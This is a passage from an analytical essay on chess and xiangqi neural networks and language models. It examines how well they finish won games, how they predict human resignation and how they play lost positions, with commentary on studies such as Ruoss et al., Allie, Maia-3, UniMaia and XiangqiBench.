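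He also argued that giving the model the history of the game might not teach it to avoid repetition. Strong players who are winning rarely let a position occur three times, so their games contain few examples of the mistake. Ruoss and colleagues also removed duplicate positions from this dataset and labelled each one without regard to the game it came from, so even a network with access to earlier moves would have learned the same value for a position's first and third appearances.

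Arjun Panickssery thought Goldberg's objections were not very serious. He pointed out in *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* that earlier moves rarely affect which move is best, and that a player could reach grandmaster strength without knowing the repetition rule if opponents did not take advantage of this. He was more doubtful about the rating of 2895. Lichess does not pair bots with people automatically, so the model would have faced only people who looked for a bot to challenge, and they may not be typical. He also noted that Ruoss and colleagues had recruited masters to comment on the games but not to play against the model.

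Members of the DeepMind team replied that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans. Panickssery accepted this and updated his post. The reply supports the claim that the bot was very strong against people, but not that it could finish its games without help. It did not include the number of draws, where most unconverted wins would appear, and the 365 results don't show how many opponents resigned or how often the bot used Stockfish.

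Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) questions whether the DeepMind model was the strongest network of its kind. Leela's developers compared it with several of their own networks on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800, using DeepMind's method of scoring every legal move without further search. Their newest networks solved more of the puzzles. The latest one did so even when it played its most probable move, a method that they said usually performs about 150 rating points worse. Like DeepMind's own puzzle scores, these results give little evidence of how the networks play when many moves win.

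Ruoss and colleagues revised their paper substantially. The original title was *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, and the later one mentions neither grandmasters nor the absence of search. Panickssery had complained that the original paper did not mention Leela. The revision compares the models with Leela, with and without search, and Leela's value network finished 119 points ahead of the 270M model in the tournament.

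In the revision, Ruoss and colleagues were also less optimistic about scale. They had originally written that their experiments suggested a large enough model with enough data could match Stockfish. They later concluded that perfect imitation was still out of reach and that a different architecture might be needed. They kept the rating of 2895, both workarounds and the discussion of indecisiveness.

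### What later search-free models changed

Schultz and colleagues, also at DeepMind, wanted to remove the need for Stockfish during play. They trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on 3.1 billion chess positions and on positions from other games. They kept the 100 percent label for forced mates and relied on the model's added prediction of Stockfish's preferred move to finish games. The model's input is either the current position, or the previous position plus the move just played, but not the whole game.

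They say that the added prediction lets the model finish games without an engine. The model reached a rating of 2923 on a scale calibrated with Stockfish, almost the same as the 2926 of Ruoss and colleagues' model. A model that regularly failed to win won positions would probably have been rated lower. But their main results are ratings for complete games, which do not show what share of won positions the model won or how it would have done without the added prediction.

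Schultz and colleagues also trained a version that writes out a small search before it chooses a move. They trained the original model further on a mixture of 60 percent its old data and 40 percent written-out searches. The searches did not teach it to find the quickest win, and it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions, so they stopped its games when either side was ahead by at least 1,200 centipawns, or about 98.8 percent on the win-percentage scale. This version's ratings therefore measure how well it reaches winning positions, but not whether it can win them.

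The original model had learned to predict Stockfish's move, and most of the later training data came from the same source. Yet the new version failed to finish won games when it chose moves by a method that did not reward quick wins. The further training may have weakened what the model had learned before. But a general tendency to seek checkmate would probably have survived a change in how the model chose its moves, so it seems more likely that the model had learned to finish games as part of predicting Stockfish's move.

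Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another 270M model, again with FEN strings as input, on the best-move labels from Ruoss and colleagues' dataset. They removed about 2.5 million positions that could arise only after a pawn had promoted, such as those with two white queens. They tested the model on such positions, many of which were probably already decided.

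The model made legal moves in 97.2 percent of positions with extra pieces, but chose Stockfish's top move in only 30.5 percent of them, compared with 56.3 percent in ordinary test positions. Unfamiliar boards seem to explain little of this drop. In puzzles with the same unusual combinations of pieces, the model chose Stockfish's top move 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent in ordinary puzzles. Puzzles usually have one correct move, while a player with an extra queen often has many good ones. The drop is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned to find moves that stand out but not to choose consistently among many good ones.

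Stockfish's recommendations may have been unstable in these positions. The model's move was among Stockfish's top three 39.5 percent of the time, but among its top five only 37.1 percent. The second figure could not be lower if the top five always included the top three. Mészáros and colleagues generated the lists separately, so Stockfish may have ordered nearly equal moves differently each time. Low agreement with Stockfish also does not mean that the model would have failed to win. The researchers measured legal moves, agreement with Stockfish, puzzle solving and playing strength, but not how often the model won from winning positions.

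The networks in *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) do not use Stockfish's labels. Maia-3 and the network trained on Leela's games both predict the game's result, so a forced mate affects the prediction only because a win usually follows. Maia-3's input also includes seven earlier positions, which may help it continue a plan or notice a repetition. The Leela-trained network's ratings are based on whole games, so they do not separately measure how well it converts won positions either.

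Leela's developers had trained networks on game records some years earlier. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes a series of networks that learned from games played by Leela's self-taught networks and became stronger than those networks. Game records can also supply the target for Leela's moves-left output, since they show how many plies remained in the game at each position.

| Model | How training treats a forced mate | Earlier positions in the input | Evidence about conversion |
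|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' move-value model | 100 percent, however long it takes | None | One example of drifting; ratings include help from Stockfish |
| Schultz and colleagues' model | 100 percent, plus Stockfish's preferred move | At most one, with the move played | Ratings from complete games; the version that writes out a search sometimes drifted |
| Mészáros and colleagues' best-move model | One best move, with ties between mates broken arbitrarily | None | Less agreement with Stockfish in positions with extra pieces |
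| Maia-3 | No separate label; learns human moves and results | Seven | Agreement with human moves does not isolate it |

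## How human-imitating models and language models play won positions

There is little evidence on how well models of human play finish won games. Zhang and colleagues put Maia and four versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them. The ratings from those games reflect openings and middlegames as much as endings. The players' comments and a separate test of how well Allie predicts human moves provide more specific evidence.

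### Late-game blunders and rising accuracy

In post-game surveys, players often complained that Allie blundered late in the game. Yet Allie became more accurate at predicting human moves as games went on, with a jump in the last few turns. Zhang and colleagues noted this conflict and pointed out that the players knew they were facing a bot. That may have influenced their views, but their complaints could still be right.

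Accuracy is an average over many positions, and easy moves dominate it. Near the end of a game, a player often has to escape from check, recapture a piece or promote a pawn, and may have few reasonable alternatives. Allie predicted the move 86.9 percent of the time when the human promoted a pawn, compared with 55.7 percent for all moves. A network can predict such moves very well and still choose the wrong move in the position that decides the game.

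The accuracy test also scores only the network's most probable move, while one version of Allie sampled its moves. A network that puts 97 percent of its probability at each turn on moves that keep the win may have excellent accuracy, but a program that samples from it will still give up the win in about 46 percent of 20-move endings (1 − 0.97²⁰).

In the test, every position comes from a game between people. If the network predicts a bad move, the next prediction still starts from the position after the human's move, so the mistake doesn't affect later positions. A bot on Lichess has to play on from its own mistakes, which can lead to positions that are rare in human games.

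Time pressure may matter too. Zhang and colleagues' test excludes moves that people made with less than 30 seconds left, but Allie was trained on those moves without any information about the clock. In a typical late position, its probabilities therefore combine the moves of people who had time to think with those of people who had almost run out. A program that samples from these probabilities will sometimes play a time-trouble blunder with plenty of time left. An opponent would see this as a weakness in the endgame, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

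In one of the published comments on how Allie finished its games, a player rated 912 described facing the version that always played its top move. The bot captured several pawns and promoted a second queen, but the player thought a human would have gone for mate with the first. This could be aimless play, but it could also be careful technique, because taking the pawns removes the opponent's last chances. The player also admitted that promoting might have been the quicker way to win.

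Another opponent, rated 1998, wrote of a version with search, "I don't think it knows what to do in the endgame", and made the same criticism of Maia. It is unclear whether the bot had been winning that game. A third player, rated 1940, thought the version that sampled made moves with no clear plan. Zhang and colleagues chose these comments as examples, so the comments suggest what can go wrong but not how often it does.

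### What the 30-second filter removes

Monroe and colleagues left positions played in time trouble out of Maia-3's training data because people play less predictably under time pressure. Once either player's clock falls below 30 seconds, the data excludes all later positions from that game, even if time added after each move brings the clock back above 30 seconds.

*UniMaia* (2026), which describes another model of human play, gives figures that suggest how much this filter removes. In a sample of Lichess games from March 2014, 37.4 percent ended in resignation, 32.5 percent when a player ran out of time, 27.2 percent in checkmate and only 0.7 percent in stalemate. A player who runs out of time has usually made some moves with less than 30 seconds left, so the filter would cut off the end of most games lost on time. It would also cut off the end of any game that reached mate or resignation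 after a time scramble. The sample is much older than Maia-3's training data, so the exact shares may differ.

The missing moves come mostly from the last stage of long games. A player who is a queen ahead may have 15 seconds to deliver mate, and may stalemate the opponent in the rush. Others give away material to keep moving, or play on with a bare king, hoping the opponent runs out of time. The remaining data contains wins that people completed quickly or with time to spare. Maia-3 should therefore learn tidier technique than blitz players really show, but from fewer examples of endings that arise only after many moves.

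The filter removes moves played in a time scramble, but the earlier positions keep the result of the whole game. If a player with a winning position later loses on time, Maia-3 trains on that position as a loss but not on the scramble moves that followed. Its predicted results can therefore reflect how often people fail to win a type of position, even where its move predictions cannot reproduce the failure.

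The positions used to test Maia-3 and Allie also exclude time trouble, so the published accuracies do not cover the stage when blitz players often have to turn a won position into a win.

### A failed attack from 2023

Carlini describes an early example from a language model. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct got a strong position against one of his coworkers, then sacrificed a rook on move 21 to start a mating attack. The attack looked dangerous but failed, and the coworker won. Carlini thought the model had played like a human.

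This is one game from 2023, played by a model that is now of historical interest, and "strong" is Carlini's own description of the position. The game fits both accounts of the model's play. The model could have copied the unsound attacks that people launch, or it could have chosen an attack in order to win and misjudged it.

Carlini's puzzle tests suggest that the model may well have misjudged positions. It solved a puzzle rated 2600, in which the right move was a queen capture that seemed to lose the queen. In another puzzle, which Carlini considered trivial, it missed the winning pawn push and moved a different pawn. A player this uneven could easily reach a winning position and then spoil it through misjudgment alone.

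### Forced mates in Chinese chess

The closest controlled test of conversion uses Chinese chess, or xiangqi, which also ends in checkmate. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a benchmark of 119 composed positions, nearly all from one classical treatise, in which Red can force mate. Chai and colleagues confirmed the wins by computer search and by hand. Twelve general-purpose language models then played Red against Pikafish, a strong engine derived from Stockfish.

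Each model played every position three times in each of two settings, for 8,568 games in all. In the main setting, the model received the updated board and a list of legal moves at every turn. It could also try a line of up to eight plies on a copy of the board, but it had to supply the opponent's replies itself. In the other setting, it received the board only at the start and had to track the pieces from then on. A game counted as a failure if the model had not won within 40 plies.

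In the main setting, the models played the engine's preferred first move in 26.1 percent of games, compared with the 3.3 percent expected from random choice. But they won only 13.9 percent of the games that began with that move, and 0.8 percent of the games that began with any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro won most often, in 22.1 percent of its games, followed by GPT-5.5 with 9.0 percent. These two models played the engine's first move at almost the same rate, 45.1 and 42.9 percent, so agreement on the first move was a poor guide to which model would win more often.

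Longer mates were much harder. The last column of the table, calculated from the win rates, shows how often a player would have to find a good enough move at each turn to win that share of games if every turn were equally difficult.

| Length of the mate | Moves Red must find | Games won, average of 12 models | Implied success per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 plies | 3 | 11.1% | 48% |
| 7 plies | 4 | 6.1% | 50% |
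| 9 plies | 5 | 2.9% | 49% |
| 11 plies | 6 | 1.8% | 51% |

The implied rate hardly changes with length, so wins may fall steeply only because longer mates give more chances to go wrong. But the turns were not equally difficult. The models found the engine's first move only about a quarter of the time. After that move, a typical 9-ply mate needs four more, and winning 13.9 percent of such games implies a success rate of about 61 percent per move. Success also depended heavily on the position. Gemini won at least once from 46 positions, but all three times from only 7 of them.

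### Why the language models failed

These failures look very different from the drifting of DeepMind's bot. In 106 of the 119 positions, Black could also force mate if it were Black's turn, so a single slow move by Red could lose the game. Of the failed games in the main setting, 77.8 percent ended before Red's forced mate would have been complete, and only 29 games reached the 40-ply limit. In 81 positions, Black threatened mate on the next move. The models failed to stop it in 23.8 percent of the games from those positions and lost at once.

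Of the models' 178 wins in the main setting, 142 took exactly as many plies as the mate the engine had found.

Lack of skill accounts for at least part of the failure. Chai and colleagues took positions that Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already won at least once, and had the models play them again with and without the tool for trying out lines. Without it, Gemini's win rate fell from 48.3 to 33.3 percent and GPT-5.5's from 39.7 to 25.4 percent, though only the second drop was statistically significant. Since the goal was the same in both versions, the difference must come from how well the models could work out what to play.

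Even with the tool, the models calculated badly. Nearly a third of the lines they tried contained an illegal move. When a model played the first move of a legal line it had tested, Pikafish's reply differed from the predicted one in 49.3 percent of cases. A different reply was not necessarily better, but it left the model in a position it had not examined.

The models resigned often, considering that every game began as a forced win. Resignations made up 9.3 percent of their commands in the last quarter of failed games. Each game contains many commands, so the share of games that ended in resignation must be higher. In the main setting, Red was checkmated or left without a legal move in 3,124 of the 4,106 failed games. Of the rest, roughly 700 to 800 appear to have ended in resignation, after subtracting those that ended through forfeits, repetition or the move limit.

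The models' resignations are weaker evidence against win-seeking than they seem. The prompt told the models to resign only if the position was truly lost, and one mistake was often enough to lose it. Resigning a lost position against an engine as strong as Pikafish gives up almost no chance of a better result, because the engine is very unlikely to miss the win. Allie mostly resigned where people had, which is evidence of imitation, but these models were explicitly told when to resign. Their resignations would be better evidence against win-seeking if the positions were still won, or if the opponent was likely to make mistakes.

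Because of a software error, the benchmark also described every move to the models as not giving check, even when it did. In two positions Pikafish could not load the board, so a simpler program usually defended instead. Those two positions accounted for 39 of the 178 wins in the main setting, and without them the average win rate falls from 4.2 to 3.3 percent.

The results are weak evidence about whether models trained on game records play to win. These models learned from text of all kinds, could reason before moving, and were told to deliver mate. Few first moves win in the test positions, whereas aimless play is most likely when dozens of moves win. In xiangqi, a player with no legal moves also loses, so Red could not spoil a win by stalemating Black, as a player can in chess.

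XiangqiBench casts doubt on a common way of testing chess models, asking for one move at a time from recorded positions. GPT-5.5 would look nearly as good as Gemini on such a test, yet it won less than half as many games. Measuring how accurately Allie and Maia-3 predict human moves could miss similar differences in how well they finish games.

### Chess games from won positions

Complete chess games between language models give only indirect evidence of how well they convert won positions. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 such games. They instructed the models, when ahead, to press the advantage and aim for a quick checkmate. No language model beat Maia-1100, the Maia network for the lowest rating band. OpenAI's o3, the strongest language model tested, was rated 1948 on their scale, compared with 2220 for Maia-1100. Newer language models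 may well do better, but the comparison shows that a network trained only to predict amateur moves can outplay language models explicitly instructed to win.

Some of the language models lost even to a player that chose moves at random, mainly because they failed to produce a legal move and forfeited. *LLM Chess* (2025) describes similar problems. In one part of that benchmark, 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally, mostly because the models did not use the required commands correctly. So a language model that leaves a won game unfinished may have had trouble with the format rather than the chess.

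Liu and colleagues also found that when the models received no earlier moves, games often ended in a draw because the same position had occurred five times. They therefore added the last ten moves to the input. This finding supports the concern that a model which sees only the current board can keep repeating positions without making progress, and it suggests that an instruction to win does not prevent this. But their counts of draws do not show how often one side had been winning.

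*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes two games in which a chess model called SOLIS drew from winning positions. Like DeepMind's model, SOLIS does not distinguish a quick mate from a slow one and has no record of earlier positions. In one game it reached a winning position against Stockfish but allowed a draw by repetition. In the other it had many winning continuations for several moves in a row and still drew. SOLIS was not imitating human moves, and two selected games are not enough to tell how often this happens.

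*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) counted how often small neural networks won two textbook endings, in 200 games against each kind of defence. Language models wrote the networks' weights from a specification, without training them on games.

| Ending | Mated a king that moved at random | Mated a king with the best defence |
|---|---|---|
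| King and rook against king | 41.5% | 1.0% |
| King and queen against king | 19.5% | 10.0% |

The networks never threw away a win by stalemating the lone king or leaving the rook or queen where the king could safely take it, but they usually made too little progress to deliver mate. Sadmine and colleagues' measure would hardly detect this failure.

A network trained on human games could learn the standard method for these endings. But blitz players often reach them with only seconds left, and Maia-3's filter would remove many of those examples.

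## Predicting when a human will resign

Three models of human play have an output for resignation: Allie, UniMaia-Aux (a version of UniMaia with further training), and Dziwniel and Lu's network. Each model implements it differently.

The UniMaia team first needed to know which games ended in resignation. Lichess records give only a coarse reason why a game ended, so the team also used the final position. If one side won without checkmate and the opponent had not run out of time, the opponent had almost certainly resigned.

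### Resignation as a move, a separate output or a type of ending

When a player resigned, Allie's training text has a resign token in place of the next move, so the model divides probability between resigning and the legal moves.

Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning if it gave the resign token a higher probability than every legal move and predicted a result below −0.9. On this scale, −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win, so −0.9 means an expected score of 5 percent.

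Comparing the resign token with individual moves can have odd effects. If the token's probability is 20 percent and eight moves have 10 percent each, Allie resigns when the predicted result is low enough, even though four out of five similar players would play on. If the token's probability is 40 percent and an obvious recapture has 45 percent, Allie recaptures.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the −0.9 limit, but it stops the network from resigning in a winning position, which is a likely mistake. A Lichess player can resign while the opponent is thinking. The record then ends with the winner to move and the resign token where the winner's move would have been, so a network trained on such games might give resignation some probability in a winning position.

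Dziwniel and Lu used a separate yes-or-no output for resignation, so the move probabilities add up to 100 percent without it. They tested the network only on recorded games, not against people.

UniMaia-Aux predicts how a game will end. It combines a network from Leela's developers with a language model that reads a written description of the players, the time control and the clocks. After further training on Lichess games from 2018, it predicts the result, the number of plies left, the time spent on a move and the type of ending, such as checkmate, resignation or a loss on time.

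This kind of forecast can be right from the opening on, long before either player has a reason to resign. It also does not identify who will resign, although the predicted result helps with that. A bot could try to use the predicted number of remaining plies to decide when to resign, but in Lichess games that prediction was off by 21 plies on average.

### The effect of a low base rate

Allie resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1 percent of those where the human had not. Because people play on in nearly every position, false positives accumulate even at this low rate.

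Zhang and colleagues do not report how common resignations were in their test. Their training data had 6.6 billion tokens from 91 million games, or about 73 tokens per game. If 35 percent of those games ended in resignation, the resign token made up about 0.5 percent of the tokens. Resignations also made up about 0.5 percent of Dziwniel and Lu's test, with 7,476 in about 1.5 million positions.

At that rate, 100,000 positions would include 500 resignations. Allie would find 432 of them and also resign in about 100 positions where the human had not. Its precision, the share of its resignations that are correct, would be about 81 percent. Since the 0.1 percent false positive rate is rounded, the true precision could be between 74 and 90 percent.

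Dziwniel and Lu report precision directly. They also report recall, the share of human resignations that the network found, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Italic figures in the table are calculated from the published ones, assuming a base rate of 0.5 percent.

| Measure | Allie | Dziwniel and Lu, with clock | Dziwniel and Lu, without clock |
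|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.4% | 44.9% | 49.7% |
| Precision | *81%* | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| F1 | *0.84* | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | *0.5%* | *1.0%* |

The newer network appears to detect about half as many resignations as Allie and produce five times as many false alarms. Its precision of 29.2 percent is still nearly 60 times the base rate.

### Why the two tests are hard to compare

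Differences between the tests probably explain much of this large gap. Zhang and colleagues used only blitz games and left out positions played in time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu kept those positions, and 38 percent of their test positions came from bullet, which is faster than blitz. In time trouble, a player with a lost position has good reason to play on because the opponent may run out of time. This makes it harder to tell from the board whether the player will resign.

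The two groups also set different standards for predicting a resignation. Because resignations are so rare, Dziwniel and Lu made each one count 20 times as much as a non-resignation when they trained that output. This pushes the output well above the true probability. If the true chance of resignation is *p*, the ideal output is

20*p* / (1 + 19*p*)

so an output of 50 percent corresponds to a true chance of only 4.8 percent. Dziwniel and Lu do not state their cutoff. If they used the customary 50 percent, the network would predict a resignation in some positions where 19 out of 20 people play on, and low precision would be partly a result of that choice. A bot that treated the raw output as its chance of resigning would also give up far too often.

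Low precision can also reflect how unpredictably people resign. Suppose that players in hopeless positions resign on a quarter of their turns, at moments nobody can foresee. Even a predictor that identified those positions perfectly and flagged them all would have a precision of 25 percent. Predicting a resignation one turn too early counts as an error, though an opponent would hardly notice the difference.

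Seen this way, Allie's result is the one that looks surprising. A precision of 81 percent would mean that about four in five people resigned on the exact turn Allie's rule picked. Allie receives every earlier move, so it may detect a fresh blunder that would shock a player into resigning, but Dziwniel and Lu's network also receives the last seven positions. The easier test positions probably explain part of the difference. Running Allie on Dziwniel and Lu's own test would have helped settle the question, but they did not do this.

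The comparison between networks with and without the clock is fairer, because both used the same test positions. From the published rates, the network with the clock correctly predicted about 360 fewer resignations but raised about 7,200 fewer false alarms. The clock may show that a losing player still has hope because the opponent is short of time. It may also help the network distinguish losses on time from resignations. About 7,200 of the test positions were the last in a game that ended without a resignation, and a network without the clock could easily misclassify a loss on time as a resignation.

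However, each figure comes from a single training run and a single cutoff. With a stricter cutoff, the network without the clock would have predicted fewer resignations and could have had higher precision. Comparing the two networks at the same recall would show how much the clock helps.

### Forecasting how the game will end

The UniMaia team tested UniMaia-Aux and Allie on the same 50,000 positions, half from Lichess games and half from over-the-board games. They scored both models with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, weighted by how often that answer is correct.

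| Source of positions | Allie: will it end in resignation? | UniMaia-Aux: will it end in resignation? | UniMaia-Aux: how will it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 2023 | 0.641 | 0.728 | 0.545 |
| Over the board, 2020–2024 | 0.093 | 0.664 | 0.649 |

*UniMaia* presents the over-the-board scores as a substantial improvement in predicting resignation, but most of the gap may come from how the measure treats constant answers. Allie predicts whether a player will resign now. The paper does not describe a way to turn this into a forecast for the whole game, and without one Allie would answer "no" in nearly every position.

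If about 76 percent of the positions come from games that ended in resignation, a model that always predicts "no" scores 0.093, and one that always predicts "yes" scores 0.66, about the same as UniMaia-Aux. UniMaia-Aux's over-the-board score for the type of ending is also no better than it would get by always predicting "resignation". It may have learned little more than that strong players in slow games usually resign.

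The Lichess scores are better evidence of skill at predicting resignations. Allie's 0.641 is consistent with always answering "no" if 25 percent of the positions come from resigned games. In that case, UniMaia-Aux's 0.728 is better than the score for always answering "no" or always answering "yes". It must be using some information about the position, the players or the clocks, though the test does not show which.

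### How often people resign

In the UniMaia team's sample of Lichess games from January 2023, 34.7 percent ended in resignation, 34.0 percent on time and 27.9 percent in checkmate. The share of resignations among all games is probably a little higher, because the team removed games shorter than 32 plies unless they ended in checkmate or a forced draw. This filter excludes most games in which a player resigned after an early blunder.

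Organised games can end very differently. Lichess4545 reports that in a 2020 league season on Lichess, 456 of 629 games ended in resignation, 68 in checkmate and 10 on time. That is nearly seven resignations for every checkmate, compared with about five for every four in the general sample. Neither source breaks these figures down by rating. The league's high share of resignations fits the usual view that serious players resign readily, but slower games or the league's habits could also explain it.

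Players also resign for social reasons. The Washington Times (2025) describes resigning a hopeless game as common sense and common courtesy. An article on Lichess says resigning shows respect, because the loser assumes the opponent will not make a mistake serious enough to change the result. It adds that players now resign later than they used to, and that online chess encourages this. The share of resignations in the UniMaia team's samples fell between 2014 and 2023, but only from 37.4 to 34.7 percent.

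These customs matter for prediction because players can make different decisions in the same position depending on the setting. A model trained on casual blitz may resign too late for a league game, even if it has learned its training data perfectly.

### Moves missing from the record

When a player resigns, the game record lacks the moves that would have shown how the winner finished the game and how the loser resisted. The gap is probably largest for strong players, who can foresee a loss earlier. A network told that both players are rated 2400 may have trained on few games at that level in which one side had to mate with a queen against a bare king.

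The few such games that exist are not typical. The loser may have played on out of stubbornness, or because the winner was short of time or had already made mistakes. A model that learns from these games learns how people play when they have chosen not to resign. Suppose 70 percent of players would resign in a position, but Allie's program does not let it resign. The remaining 30 percent of the probability is divided among the moves, so Allie plays like the minority who keep playing.

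Weaker players' games can supply some of the missing endings. Allie represents each rating as a blend of two learned tokens, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, so what it learns from beginners' endings can affect how it plays at higher ratings. It may then finish a game correctly, but not as strong players would. Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

Resignation also distorts predictions of the result, because a network can learn that a position is hopeless from players who resigned without testing whether it was. Suppose players would score 10 percent on average from a certain bad position if they always played on, but 80 percent of them resign immediately. If the other 20 percent score 10 percent, the average score in the records is only 2 percent. On Allie's scale, the position is then worth −0.96 instead of −0.8, and it falls below the −0.9 limit only because so many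 players resigned.

Labels from Stockfish avoid this problem, but a training set of positions from human games will still contain few of the positions that would have arisen if players had not resigned.

### Whether language models write "0-1"

A PGN game normally ends with its result, written as "0-1" if Black won. A language model playing White in a lost position could write "0-1" instead of its next move, which would be its closest equivalent to resigning.

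The published tests of move prediction would hide this behaviour. When GPT-3.5 did not give a legal move, Zhang and colleagues played a random one. The UniMaia team did the same and, where possible, restricted language models to text in the form of a move. These rules would have replaced any "0-1" with a random move or prevented the model from writing it. Zhang and colleagues' header also gave the result as a draw, which would have made a model that kept the record consistent less likely to write "0-1". The UniMaia team left the result out of its version of the header.

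Some reported resignations by language models result from a rule the experimenter set. In an informal test of ChatGPT on Chess.com, the experimenter counted any attempt at an illegal move as a resignation. Such attempts show that the model lost track of the game or the requested format, not that it judged its position lost. In one of those games, ChatGPT replied with ten moves that ended in its own checkmate, possibly because it was completing the record of a lost game. The experimenter asked again in a new chat, and ChatGPT resumed playing.

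Even a clear "0-1" would be ambiguous, because games lost on time or by checkmate end with the same text. A better test would leave the result out of the header and measure the probability the model assigns to "0-1" on each turn of a lost game. If the model imitates people, that probability should rise and fall with how often players of the stated rating resign in similar positions.

### Whether resigning shows imitation

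Resigning never improves the result of the current game. If a model resigns in positions that still offer a small chance of a draw, a natural explanation is that it is imitating the human players in its training games.

Even a person who wants to win may resign to save time. Suppose a new game takes eight minutes and yields half a point on average, or about 0.06 points per minute. If playing on in a lost game takes two more minutes and has a 2 percent chance of a draw, it yields only 0.005 points per minute. Someone who wants as many points as possible in an evening should resign and start again. Allie doesn't benefit from the saved time, so its resignations seem to copy a decision that made sense for the people in its data.

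Players sometimes resign when they should play on. The Washington Times gives the example of Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, who misjudged a resignation in an online game in 2025. A model trained on such games learns to predict mistaken resignations as well as sensible ones.

A simple threshold, which a programmer can add to any engine, could also explain Allie's resignations. The best evidence that Allie does more than this is its false-positive rate. If, say, 3 percent of all positions fall below the −0.9 threshold, the threshold alone would trigger resignation in at least 2.5 percent of the positions where people had not resigned. Allie resigned in only 0.1 percent of them. The resign token therefore seems to distinguish lost positions where people resign from those where they play on. Zhang and colleagues could confirm this by reporting how the threshold performs alone.

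Opponents' comments are too few to add much. One player, rated 1640, wrote that Allie "resigned at the exact time a human would". Another, rated 1940, had never got it to resign, and a third, rated 2038, had expected it to resign, but it did not. All three played the version that samples its moves.

The way the model resigns is limited evidence about how the rest of it works, because resignation depends on the designers' choices. They put a resign token in the vocabulary, trained the network to predict it and decided when the program should act on it. They could combine the same token with a search that picks moves by predicted result, which would produce a bot that resigns like a person but otherwise plays to win. Maia also learned its moves from people, but it cannot resign.

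Changing the clock would not settle the question either. An imitator should resign less often when the opponent is nearly out of time, because people do, but so should a player trying to save the game. A more informative test would use positions where people resign even though the game can still be saved. An imitator should resign in many of them, while a player who wanted the best result should play on. Allie's −0.9 limit interferes with this test because it blocks resignation wherever the network detects a reasonable chance of survival.

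## What predictors do when they are lost

A player who does not resign a lost game can drift, making moves that neither delay the loss nor make the win harder. They can resist, choosing the moves that hold out longest against perfect play. Or they can try a swindle, a move chosen because this particular opponent may answer it wrongly, even if it loses faster against perfect play.

### A choice between two losing moves

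Suppose Black is lost and has two reasonable moves. The figures in this example are invented, except for the win percentages, which follow from the Lichess formula.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's score for Black | −600 | −900 |
| Win percentage | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Chance that the opponent errs in reply | 2% | 25% |
| Black's expected score if an error gives a draw and a correct reply wins | 1.0% | 12.5% |

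An engine-distilled model would play A. The two win percentages are about eight bins apart, so prediction errors are unlikely to reverse their order. If both moves were 900 centipawns worse, they would share the lowest bin, and the model would choose almost arbitrarily and might play B. A player who simply resists would probably also choose A, since a position with a smaller deficit usually takes longer to lose.

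A player who wants the best result and has a good model of the opponent would choose B. The last row of the table ignores Black's later chances if the opponent replies correctly. If we use the win percentages to estimate those chances, A is worth 10.7 percent and B 15.1 percent. B is still better, but only because this opponent errs so often. If the opponent erred after B only 10 percent of the time, B would be worth 8.2 percent and A would be the better choice. The best choice for a player trying to save the game therefore depends on how likely the opponent is to err.

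A model that imitates humans would play whatever similar players play. If 55 percent of them choose move A and 35 percent choose move B, a program that always plays the most probable move will choose A every time, while one that samples will choose B in about a third of games. In a position where most players would set a trap, both programs will usually set it too.

### What counts as a swindle attempt

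A move can be defined as an attempted trap if the position is lost and the move makes a typical opponent much more likely to err than the engine's best defence would. The attempt need not succeed. The most informative attempts are those that worsen the position by the engine's evaluation, because a trap that doesn't may also be the engine's first choice.

The usual measure of move quality is centipawn loss, which is how far a move falls below the engine's best. By this measure, move B is a 300-centipawn error. Researchers who use this measure alone can therefore mistake a good swindler for a player who collapses when losing.

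No known study counts swindle attempts by predictors trained on game records. The direct evidence is a few opponents' comments, some remarks by chess masters and one published loss.

### Comments from Allie's opponents

The player rated 1640 who praised the timing of Allie's resignation also told Zhang and colleagues that, like a human, it "got weaker and sort of 'demotivated'" as it was losing. This description fits a network that copies discouraged players better than it fits one that chooses moves to save the game. But it is one person's impression, and Allie sampled its moves, which produces blunders at any stage.

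A player rated 2004 who played against the version with adaptive search thought its least human trait was its willingness to trade pieces when it was a full piece down. Players who are behind usually avoid trades because each one makes the opponent's win simpler. The player suspected that bots of all strengths don't account for how an objectively worse move can be better in practice if it makes the opponent more likely to blunder later.

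The design of Allie's search may help explain this. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the search in effect multiplies each move's human probability by exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the predicted result from −1 to 1 and λ sets how closely the search keeps to the human probabilities. If λ is 0.1, scoring 0.3 higher than another move multiplies a move's relative probability by about 20, but scoring 0.02 higher multiplies it by only about 1.2. When every move scores close to −1, the search therefore changes little, and the bot plays much as its imitation network would. The search also looks for the opponent's good replies, so it probably undervalues traps that people would fall into.

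A third player, rated 2038, complained that Allie had dropped a piece in both of their games through what looked like a bad sacrifice. The player could hardly find a line in which the sacrifice led to anything without two or more outright blunders in a row. It is unclear from the comment whether Allie was already losing, so this could have been a desperate swindle or an ordinary mistake.

### Why DeepMind's model sets difficult problems

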